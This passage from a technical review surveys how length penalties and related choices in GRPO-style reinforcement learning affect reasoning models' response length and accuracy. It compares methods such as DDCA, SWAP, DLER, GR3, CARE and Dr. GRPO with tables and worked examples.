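Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the accuracy losses to two faults in gated penalties. Their starting point is a reward of 1 − γ|y| for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If n of the G responses are correct and their average length is L̄, a correct response exceeds the group's average reward by

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(|y| - \frac{n}{G}\bar{L}\right)$$

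The formula compares the length of a correct response with only a fraction n/G of the average correct length L̄, because the wrong responses enter the average with a length penalty of zero. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

In the example, the correct responses average 6,000 tokens and half the group is correct, so the baseline is 3,000. The 4,000-token response is shorter than the average correct one but is still penalized for the 1,000 tokens above the baseline. The 8,000-token response is penalized for 5,000 tokens, which subtracts 0.75 and turns its 0.50 for correctness into −0.25. With the full baseline of 6,000, it would be penalized for 2,000 tokens and keep +0.20. The dilution doesn't change the order of the two correct responses, but it removes most of the difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses.

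The second fault is the difficulty-penalty mismatch. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, so a fixed penalty per token is highest in total where length is most necessary. At a penalty of 0.15 per 1,000 tokens, a correct solution longer than about 6,700 tokens receives a negative total reward. Peng and colleagues add that a penalty low enough for hard problems is too low to remove unnecessary tokens on easy ones.

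Their own results contradict that last point. GRPO with a linear penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 1,683 tokens to 421, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The penalty was too strong on these easy problems, as expected from the first worked example, because GRPO's division restores a weak penalty to full strength once every response is correct.

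Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, corrects both faults. It calculates separate advantages for correctness and length, compares the lengths of correct responses only with one another, and multiplies the length advantage by the pass rate. It also does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the four correct responses of 1,000 to 1,300 tokens, with a penalty weight of 0.2, the length advantages would range from +0.08 to −0.08 instead of +1.34 to −1.34.

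They then removed one correction at a time. Without the scaling by pass rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 26.5% to 21.9%, the model's level before training. Without the separate baseline, it dropped only to 25.4% and MATH-500 accuracy was unchanged, but responses to MATH-500 problems grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. So the mismatch caused most of the accuracy loss, and dilution mainly made the shortening less effective. This doesn't quite fit the theory that dilution penalises correct responses too heavily.

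### Penalising part of a response

All the penalties described so far give a response one score, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. If a response contains a decisive step followed by three unnecessary checks, a negative advantage discourages the step along with the checks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this credit confounding in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

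They first split a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning into segments at points of high uncertainty, where words such as "wait" and "maybe" are common. Dropping the last segment reduced reasoning tokens on MATH-500 by 26.8% and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Their penalty therefore targets late, uncertain tokens. It applies only to correct responses longer than the shortest correct one in the group, and only to tokens past that length where the model's next-word distribution is unusually spread out.

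To check whether this choice of tokens matters, they penalised the same number of random tokens instead. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.5% with random tokens and 91.7% with targeted ones. The random version also produced shorter responses (1,734 tokens compared with 2,103), so some of the lower accuracy may come from the extra shortening rather than from penalising the wrong tokens.

SWAP, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assigns the penalty to whole steps. It splits the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and, after each chunk k, measures the average log-probability ℓₖ that the model gives to the correct answer. The gain gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁ shows how much the chunk helped. A response longer than the median correct response in its group, L_target, incurs a total penalty P, which SWAP divides among the steps with weights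 wₖ that sum to 1:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{|y| - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-g_k/\tau}$$

The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights shift the penalty away from useful steps. Suppose a 6,000-token response has a target of 4,000 tokens, and λ and τ are both 1. The total penalty is 0.5. If the response has two steps, with gains of 1 and 0, the useful step receives a penalty of 0.13 and the useless one 0.37.

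Each step also earns a reward for progress:

$$r_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right) - P\,w_k$$

The first term is positive only if the correct answer has become more likely than at any earlier point, so a model gets no credit for lowering that probability and then restoring it. SWAP gives step rewards only to correct responses. It normalises the rewards among those responses, then gives each token the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards, so a preparatory step can receive credit for later progress.

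Comparing four of the versions the team trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model helps separate the effects. The figures are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| One penalty for the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Progress reward, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
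| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Spreading the penalty evenly is as accurate as SWAP but uses about a third more tokens, so protecting the useful steps from the penalty shortened the output here without improving accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came with the progress reward, a separate training signal that would probably help even without a length penalty. The results are therefore only weak evidence that credit confounding causes ordinary penalties to reduce accuracy.

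### Is the penalty to blame at all?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the search for a better penalty is largely misplaced, because plain truncation is enough once the reinforcement learning works properly. They identify three problems with the reinforcement learning.

The first is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Rewards become noisy when truncation gives many unfinished responses zero. If only one response in a group of 16 is correct and within the limit, it gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 each if eight are. Liu and colleagues still subtract the group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the single correct response gets less than twice the advantage of each of the eight. On AIME 2024, GRPO's accuracy kept falling as responses shortened. With batch-wise division, accuracy began to recover after about 100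 steps and was around 3% higher than GRPO's at about the same length.

This change would also make the size of the penalty matter again in the first worked example. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the shortest of the four correct responses scores 0.0015 above the average. Dividing that by a batch standard deviation of, say, 0.4 gives an advantage of about 0.004 instead of 1.34.

The second problem is clipping, which limits the size of an update. Only about 1% of tokens reached the limit, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Clipping removes their contribution to the update, so the policy settles too early on a narrow set of responses. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit to keep these tokens in training.

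Third, at a limit of 4,000 tokens, nearly half the questions early in training had no successful responses in 16 attempts, and later almost 40% had only successful ones. Liu and colleagues discard both kinds and sample new questions until the batch is full. Without this step, responses levelled off at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas with it they first shrank and then grew again to use the available space.

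Liu and colleagues report that, with all three changes, responses were over 70% shorter than the original 7-billion-parameter model's, with no loss of accuracy on AIME 2024. Other penalties they tried in the same recipe shifted the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve on what truncation could achieve.

Li and colleagues tested the released DLER models and only partly confirmed this. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was more accurate than its starting model on all four maths benchmarks. The larger model beat its starting model on the two easier benchmarks but scored lower on AIME 2024 (49.5% against 52.4%) and AIME 2025 (35.6% against 39.4%). Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they also reported DLER's successes. A hard length limit may be too tight for the most difficult problems, even with better optimisation.

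Even if the claim is only partly true, it matters for penalty sweeps. Batch-wise division changed accuracy with the same model, the same truncation penalty and about the same number of tokens, so lost tokens can't explain the difference. When accuracy falls in a sweep, the policy may have lost reasoning it needed, or the penalty may have trained it to give wrong guesses instead of long correct answers. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by sweeping a single formula. If another penalty gives higher accuracy at the same average length, at least part of the first loss came from how the researchers penalized length. Even the best accuracy measured at a given length is only a lower bound on what is possible at that length.

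## Penalty sweeps: what shorter reasoning costs

To measure how shortening reasoning affects performance, researchers need policies that differ only in how training controlled their length. Such policies are hard to produce because other training details also change length. In a trial run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues used the DAPO recipe's default batch settings, which update the policy many times on each batch of responses. Responses got shorter and test scores fell, although the researchers were not testing a length penalty. With one update per batch, responses grew steadily and scores did not fall. A difference in length between two published policies may therefore have little to do with a length penalty.

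### One setup, many penalties

For the sweep, Nohara and colleagues trained three models on maths problems: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill-1.5B), which had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They also trained R1-Distill-1.5B on programming problems. Every run sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts per step, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and no KL penalty. All runs of the same model on the same task had the same number of steps.

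On R1-Distill-1.5B, the sweep covers RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths, and two objectives without a penalty. On the other two models, it varies only ALP. Setting ALP's coefficient to zero gives the unpenalised baseline, so these policies lie on a single scale of penalty strength.

For R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy rose with average length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. This happened on all four maths benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500) and on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP+. In maths, all three penalty formulas produced this pattern.

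The largest difference was on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Base. The best ALP policy answered 24.7% correctly with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalised policy answered 19.5% correctly with more than 12,000. Each accuracy figure comes from 64 responses to each of 30 problems, so the sampling error is about one percentage point. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap, because each point on the curve is a single run. One ALP run on R1-Distill-1.5B failed outright, then succeeded when the team restarted it with identical settings.

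The pattern was milder for Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy peaked within the ALP runs on every maths benchmark except AIME 2025, but the unpenalised policy matched or slightly exceeded that peak. A penalty could save tokens for this model, but it didn't improve accuracy.

AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, was an exception for both Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that even their longest policies were below the best length for these problems. So for Qwen3-4B-Base, a penalty that improved accuracy on AIME 2024 reduced it on AIME 2025.

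The researchers checked two other explanations for the peak, both on R1-Distill-1.5B. Heavily penalised policies process fewer tokens in training, so they might have learned less. But they still did worse when the researchers compared all policies after the same amount of computing time, which gave the policies with short responses more training steps. The evaluation limit of 32,000 tokens might also have cut off long responses before they reached an answer, but doubling it did not change the pattern.

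In the second check, most responses that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, so they were probably never going to finish. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from these responses running on indefinitely and never giving an answer, but a token limit that was too low can't explain the drop.

Nohara and colleagues also tried group filtered policy optimization (GFPO, 2025), which leaves the rewards unchanged but samples a large group of responses and trains on only some of them. In their version, the policy learned from the 8 shortest of 16. They could not reproduce the shortening reported for GFPO. On both R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, responses grew longer than under the unpenalised baseline, especially late in training. They suggest that the filter discards long wrong responses before the update, so training never makes those responses less likely. They tested only this simplest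 configuration and left GFPO out of the main comparison.

### Mode accuracy and mode leakage

A policy that reasons for longer could lose accuracy in two ways. It could settle on wrong answers more often, or it could still favour the right answer but give it less consistently. Nohara and colleagues separate the two by looking at the most common answer, or mode, among many responses to the same problem. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of responses that give some other answer:

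$$\text{Mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - p_q\right)$$

where Q is the set of problems and p_q is the share of responses to problem q that give the most common answer. For code, where two correct programs can look quite different, they count programs as the same answer if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

In the following invented example, three policies each write ten responses to each of four problems.

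| | Short reasoning | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, by problem | 6, 6, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7, 7, 7, 4 |
| Responses with the most common answer | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 7, 7, 7, 4 |
| Sample accuracy | 45% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The medium policy gives the same wrong answer to the fourth problem eight times out of ten. The long policy gets that problem right four times and gives different wrong answers the other six times, so its most common answer is correct. But it also makes more stray errors on the three problems that the medium policy almost always solves, so its sample accuracy is lower than the medium policy's even though its mode accuracy is higher.

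The real policies behaved much like this. On MATH-500, mode accuracy kept rising with length for all three models, even where sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. The same happened with R1-Distill-1.5B on MBPP+. Leakage rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths, as in the table. On AIME 2025, sample accuracy and mode accuracy were both still rising for the two Qwen3 models, and no gap opened between the two measures.

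Nohara and colleagues adapt this explanation from *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2025), which studied what happens when one makes a fixed model reason for longer. That paper treats answers as points on a line. The policy's answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ_π², and the reward is a bell curve of variance σ_r² around the correct answer. If d is the distance between the two centres, the expected reward is proportional to

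$$\frac{1}{s}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

which is largest when s = d. If the typical answer is wrong, some spread helps, because a few responses land on the correct one. Too much spread moves most responses away from it again. Ghosal and colleagues held the centre fixed and varied the spread. In the trained policies both changed: the typical answer was correct more often, but the answers were also more spread out. In this model, spread hurts most when d is small, so a policy whose typical answer is right has the most to lose from scattering. Answers to maths problems don't really lie on a line, of course, so this is an analogy rather than a fitted model.

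The two measures show where accuracy is lost, but not why long reasoning makes answers scatter. Some of the scatter may come from responses that never finish rather than from wrong answers. Those responses have no answer to match the mode, so they could also add to leakage.

For a user who samples one response, tokens beyond the peak are overthinking by definition. A user who samples many responses and takes a majority vote may benefit from them. In the invented example, the long policy can get all four problems right with majority voting, but voting can't help the medium policy with the fourth problem because it usually gives the same wrong answer. However, ten responses of 12,000 tokens use 20 times as many tokens as one response of 6,000.

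### The same length at different costs

ALP, RLOO-LP and DRPO gave similar curves. Li and colleagues compared methods that differ more, again starting from R1-Distill-1.5B. The table gives accuracy in percent and average response length after 800 training steps. "Group-relative" is Arora and Zanette's penalty on correct responses.

| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
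| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Group-relative, coefficient 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Group-relative, coefficient 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Truncation at 4,000 tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score by 8.5 points but lowered the MATH-500 score by less than one point, while removing three quarters of the tokens on MATH-500. By contrast, the group-relative penalty described earlier hurt performance only on MATH-500.

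On MATH-500, truncation at 4,000 tokens and the weaker group-relative penalty produced responses of almost the same average length, but accuracy was 86.5% with truncation and 76.0% with the penalty. Average length can't explain a gap that large. The two policies may have divided their tokens differently among the problems, with the group-relative policy cutting its responses to the easiest ones to almost nothing. A curve of accuracy against average length doesn't show how a policy divides its tokens, so two policies with the same average length can treat individual problems very differently.

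Accuracy lost to shorter reasoning can be measured against ordinary training or against the starting model. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 with 16,531 tokens per response. The policy trained with truncation at 4,000 tokens scored 32.5% with about a fifth of that length. It did no worse than the starting model, but it missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. On MATH-500, both group-relative policies scored below the starting model's 83.9%.

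Li and colleagues also varied the strength α of their own penalty, GR3. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and average length in tokens.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0, 16,531 | 23.6, 15,799 | 70.8, 9,351 | 83.9, 5,399 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 39.6, 13,054 | 31.4, 12,985 | 81.9, 9,917 | 85.6, 7,138 |
| α = 0.10 | 43.2, 10,759 | 31.7, 10,701 | 83.0, 6,235 | 88.2, 3,419 |
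| α = 0.20 | 45.1, 10,174 | 32.4, 10,250 | 83.0, 4,887 | 88.9, 2,838 |
| α = 0.33 | 45.2, 8,381 | 32.8, 8,137 | 81.6, 4,153 | 89.3, 2,214 |
| α = 0.50 | 40.5, 7,923 | 29.6, 7,399 | 82.3, 3,245 | 87.1, 1,705 |
| α = 1.00 | 34.9, 6,316 | 27.4, 5,927 | 75.2, 1,754 | 83.0, 848 |

Three of the four columns peak at α = 0.33, though the neighbouring value of 0.20 is practically as good. This supports Nohara and colleagues' result, which used the same starting model but a different penalty and training setup. The plain GRPO score on AIME 2024 is 1.4 points lower here than in the comparison at step 800, so differences of a point or two mean little.

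The benchmarks differ in how much the model can shorten its reasoning before accuracy drops. On AMC 2023, average length fell from almost 10,000 tokens to just over 3,200 with no measurable effect on accuracy, which stayed between 81.6% and 83.0%. On MATH-500, the strongest penalty made responses 84% shorter than the starting model's. Accuracy was less than one point below that model's, but more than six points below the best policy's. On AIME 2024, raising α from 0.33 to 0.50 shortened responses by only about 5% but lowered accuracy by almost five points. Such a large drop from so small a reduction in length suggests that the stronger penalty also interfered with learning.

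Plain GRPO lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Training with GR3 instead shortened them to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. On AIME 2024, GR3 scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 for plain GRPO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GR3 used 31% fewer tokens than plain GRPO but scored slightly lower, at 41.6% compared with 42.4%.

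Li and colleagues suggest that a length penalty can improve accuracy because a long response spreads the reward over many tokens that contributed little, so the decisive steps receive less of the learning signal. In their example, a figure skater faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The GR3 model subtracts six full turns, is left with 90 degrees, checks the direction once and answers "east". The plain GRPO model also works out the 90 degrees and the direction early on, but then goes over the meaning of "right" and the same division several more times and never gives a final answer. One hand-picked example can't establish how often this happens, but it fits the scatter in Nohara and colleagues' policies, where the reasoning contained the correct answer and the response still failed.

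Liu and colleagues' DLER recipe, which uses truncation, provides further evidence that some of the accuracy loss comes from training. With only a small training dataset, their method shortened responses by 55% but reduced accuracy on some tasks. They then selectively merged the trained weights with the original ones, without further training. This recovered the accuracy and kept responses 47% shorter than the original model's. Evidently, most of the shortening was compatible with the original accuracy, and the loss on those tasks was largely a side effect of how training had changed the weights.

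### Questions that depend on length

Benchmark averages combine questions that a model always solves with questions it never solves. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, looked at each question separately. They sampled 64 responses per question on GSM8K and MATH-500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before any further training. They measured each response's length in standard deviations from the mean length of the correct responses to the same question.

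Length mattered mainly for partially solvable questions, which the model gets right more than 25% and up to 75% of the time. Accuracy on these was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when responses were longer or shorter than that. Accuracy stayed high on easier questions at nearly every length and stayed low on harder ones. Two Gemma 4 models and a distilled Llama model showed broadly similar but less clear patterns.

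Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 72% and 94% of the easy questions had 64 correct responses out of 64, so length could not have affected accuracy on those questions. The flat line for hard questions is more informative, because accuracy had plenty of room to improve and was no higher for longer responses. But the lengths were not randomly assigned. A response may be long because the model had already gone wrong and was trying to recover, in which case stopping it sooner would not have produced a correct answer.

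He and colleagues therefore also changed the length through training. They used two simple rewards with GRPO,

$$R_{\text{short}} = v - \frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}, \qquad R_{\text{long}} = v + \frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}$$

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the limit L_max is 6,144 tokens. They then compared each question's accuracy with the untrained model's. Under the short reward, accuracy on the hardest and easiest questions hardly changed. Many questions that the untrained model had solved 25% to 50% of the time improved, even though the responses were much shorter. Under the long reward, partially solvable questions got better in some cases and worse in others.

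Both rewards also include the same correctness term, so some of the improvement under the short reward may have nothing to do with length. But the correctness term is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because results under the long reward were mixed.

The finding about hard questions seems to conflict with Nohara and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, their hardest benchmark, where policies with longer outputs did better. Different training limits may explain much of this. The policies in He and colleagues' study could write at most 6,144 tokens during training, while those in Nohara and colleagues' study could write 16,000. An experiment with the lower limit can't show whether a hard problem would benefit from 12,000 tokens. The measurements also differ in scale. A rise in accuracy from 5% to 10% on a hard question looks nearly flat on a plot that runs to 100%, but such gains add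 up across a benchmark.

### When length rewards backfire

The short reward did not reliably keep responses short. With Qwen3-4B, average length fell at first and then rose. Correct responses kept getting shorter, but wrong ones grew, and fewer responses contained an answer that the checker could read. With Qwen3-1.7B, length fell gradually until about step 35 and then collapsed, and accuracy dropped even among responses with a readable answer. Only Qwen3-8B stayed fairly stable, with a small rebound late in training.

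He and colleagues conjecture that constant pressure to shorten responses damages the model's ability to finish a solution, leaving responses that are incoherent and run on. The strength of this penalty probably contributed. A correct response of 6,000 tokens earns 0.02 and a wrong guess of 100 tokens earns −0.02, so a long correct solution earns only 0.04 more than a quick wrong guess. The penalty also applies to wrong responses, as does the Kimi k1.5 penalty that made training collapse in Li and colleagues' tests. These runs are therefore evidence against strong penalties that also apply to wrong responses, but they provide little evidence about gentler ones.

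The long reward made responses longer, and they soon approached the limit. The share of responses with a readable answer fell to about 35% for Qwen3-1.7B and 40% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy among readable answers hardly changed. The models mostly reached the limit before giving an answer, rather than reasoning their way to wrong ones.

He and colleagues also counted sentences with phrases typical of circular reasoning, such as repeated checking, early and late in training. Under the long reward, the share of such sentences rose, and it rose more on questions whose responses had grown more. The researchers chose the phrases by reading responses from unstable stretches of training, so the measure was likely to find repetition there. Still, the result agrees with the repetition Yeo and colleagues saw when their reward favored longer wrong responses.

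Their own method, CARE, chooses the direction of the length reward separately for each question. It sorts 16 responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. CARE uses the short reward if the shorter half is more accurate, the long reward if the longer half is, and a reward for correctness alone if they tie. The table gives average accuracy and length over AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and HMMT 2026, another set of competition problems.

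| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1%, 11,586 | 52.7%, 11,078 | 52.9%, 11,200 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 | 57.4%, 6,907 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE is 1.0 to 2.6 points more accurate than plain GRPO and uses 8% to 11% fewer tokens. One reason may be that it makes no length adjustment when every response to a question is correct, since the two halves then tie. On those questions, GRPO turns even a weak length penalty into a strong one.

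The direction that CARE picks is noisy, because two halves of eight responses often differ by chance. Recalculating it from a random 8 of the 16 responses gave the original direction only about three quarters of the time, excluding questions where the full group had tied. Two separate groups would presumably agree less often, since each smaller sample was drawn from the same 16 responses it was compared with.

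The GRPO row also shows that a baseline can contain a hidden length penalty. Its reward has no length term, yet responses became 22% to 30% shorter. The likely cause is truncation at the training limit. The untrained models averaged over 11,000 tokens on these benchmarks, and any response that hadn't reached an answer by 6,144 tokens received no reward. Treating such a policy as an "unpenalised" baseline leads a study to underestimate how much its penalty shortens responses.

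### Length penalties in released models

All these experiments use models with at most 8 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models use length penalties too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, describes two released models trained with different length penalties. For reasoning and agent tasks, the main model's reward combines outcome correctness, a length penalty and a term for keeping to one language. The team reduced the length penalty for the second model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, to explore what longer reasoning could achieve.

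DeepSeek-AI's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so reducing the length penalty weakens its effect even on questions the policy always solves.

DeepSeek-AI reports that the main model, V3.2, performed comparably to GPT-5, while Speciale was on a par with Gemini 3.0 Pro and performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) recommended V3.2 for everyday use because it balanced reasoning and length, and said Speciale was better on complex tasks but used more tokens. One would expect this trade-off if hard problems need long reasoning and ordinary requests don't.

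The pair isn't a penalty sweep, however, because the two models differ in more than the length penalty. The main model's reinforcement learning covered reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences, while Speciale trained only on reasoning data. DeepSeek-AI also gave Speciale the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, a project on mathematical proofs, which could well have helped at a mathematics olympiad regardless of the length penalty. This comparison therefore can't show how much of Speciale's advantage comes from longer reasoning.

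Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Toggle, a training method that alternates between phases with and without a token budget. Moonshot reports that Toggle cuts output tokens by 25% to 30% with a negligible loss in performance, and that the model can still make good use of extra tokens. Alternating makes sense if a permanent budget would teach the model to give up on problems that need more tokens. The saving is smaller than the cuts of half or more in many of the small-model experiments, so Toggle may have removed only the tokens that were easiest to spare. A negligible average loss can still hide a larger one on the hardest problems. For example, truncating Li and colleagues' policy at 4,000 tokens would have seemed almost harmless if the policy had been tested only on MATH-500.

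## Where overthinking comes from: the objective, the data and the shared policy

A length penalty can reduce overthinking without showing what causes it. In chat training, a reward model that favours longer text is an obvious possible cause. In RLVR, the checker's reward doesn't depend on length, so the extra length must have another cause. Researchers have proposed several: the way the objective weights long responses, the difficulty of the training problems, and the use of one policy for both easy and hard problems.

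### Repeated solutions to easy problems

Chen and colleagues measured overthinking in two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to add 2 and 3. In one response, QwQ reached the answer after 39 tokens, then solved the problem 12 more times and stopped at 901 tokens. It counted objects, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and repeated several of its earlier arguments.

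The researchers used another language model to split responses to three sets of maths problems into solutions, meaning stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. QwQ and R1 both produced more solutions for easier problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH-500, they averaged 3.7 and 4.6 solutions respectively, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest. Total length still increased with difficulty, because solutions to harder problems were longer.

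Despite the 92% figure, continuing after the first solution can be worthwhile, because a model can't look up the correct answer and a second attempt sometimes corrects the first. But checking is least useful on easy problems, where the first solution is nearly always right, and these models repeated themselves most on those problems.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then divides the response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong responses have an advantage of −1 and lengths of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Each token of the shorter response gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the longer one gets −0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this smaller penalty per token teaches the policy to prefer long responses when it is wrong. If both responses were correct and had an advantage of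 +1, the shorter one would get +0.01 per token and the longer one +0.001, which favours brevity.

The two effects can cancel. If a group has one correct and one wrong response at each of two lengths, 100 and 1,000 tokens, the per-token weights are +0.01 and −0.01 at the shorter length and +0.001 and −0.001 at the longer. The division matters when wrong responses tend to be longer. With a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000, the objective without the division would discourage each token of the wrong response as strongly as it encourages each token of the correct one. With the division, it discourages them only a tenth as strongly. In this example, the division weakens the pressure against long wrong responses but doesn't create any new pressure towards length.

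Wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that R1-Distill-1.5B's correct responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. The difference also appears in Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model (529 tokens for correct responses and 1,107 for wrong ones). Hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, which explains part of the difference. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports longer wrong responses, but adds that correct responses to the same question can become long through excessive reflection.

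To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues changed the algorithm to divide by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with both the original algorithm and Dr. GRPO, using a reward for correctness alone and no KL penalty.

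Responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO, but not in the same way under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of overall accuracy. Responses also grew less under Dr. GRPO on a Llama model with extra maths pretraining.

So the early growth in length, which came with better results, doesn't depend on the division. Much of the later growth apparently does, and the shorter wrong responses fit the explanation. However, the experiment removed two divisions at once, and the other one, by the standard deviation, could also affect length.

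The length division appears in PPO code as well as in GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. If responses get longer in a PPO run, the division may therefore still be a cause.

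### Learning only from wrong responses

If wrong responses cause much of the growth, training only on correct ones might limit it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models. They calculated advantages for all responses as usual, then dropped either the wrong or the correct ones before each update.

Training without the wrong responses lowered the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.3% to 49.2%, while training only on wrong responses left it almost unchanged at 54.9%. The smaller model improved in both cases.

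The researchers also tested the policies with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which indirectly measures how much the policies relied on long reasoning. On AIME 2024, the limit lowered the larger model's score by 3.9 points after training on wrong responses and by 1.3 after training on correct ones. For the smaller model, the drops were 5.3 and 3.8 points. This fits the idea that training on wrong responses encourages longer reasoning. But before training, the same limit had lowered the models' scores by 16.0 and 9.6 points, so training on wrong responses alone also made them less dependent on long reasoning. The training runs had the same 8,192-token limit, which probably outweighed any encouragement to reason at length.

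### When removing the division makes responses longer

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the length division can have the opposite effect. The paper studied GSPO (2025), a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Like GRPO, GSPO gives each token of a response equal credit and effectively divides by length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with both methods and changed only the loss. Responses grew with GRPO and shrank with GSPO.

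The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 2,611 tokens with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the averages were 6,757 and 11,014. Accuracy also improved. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 76.7% with GSPO and 83.6% with LUSPO.

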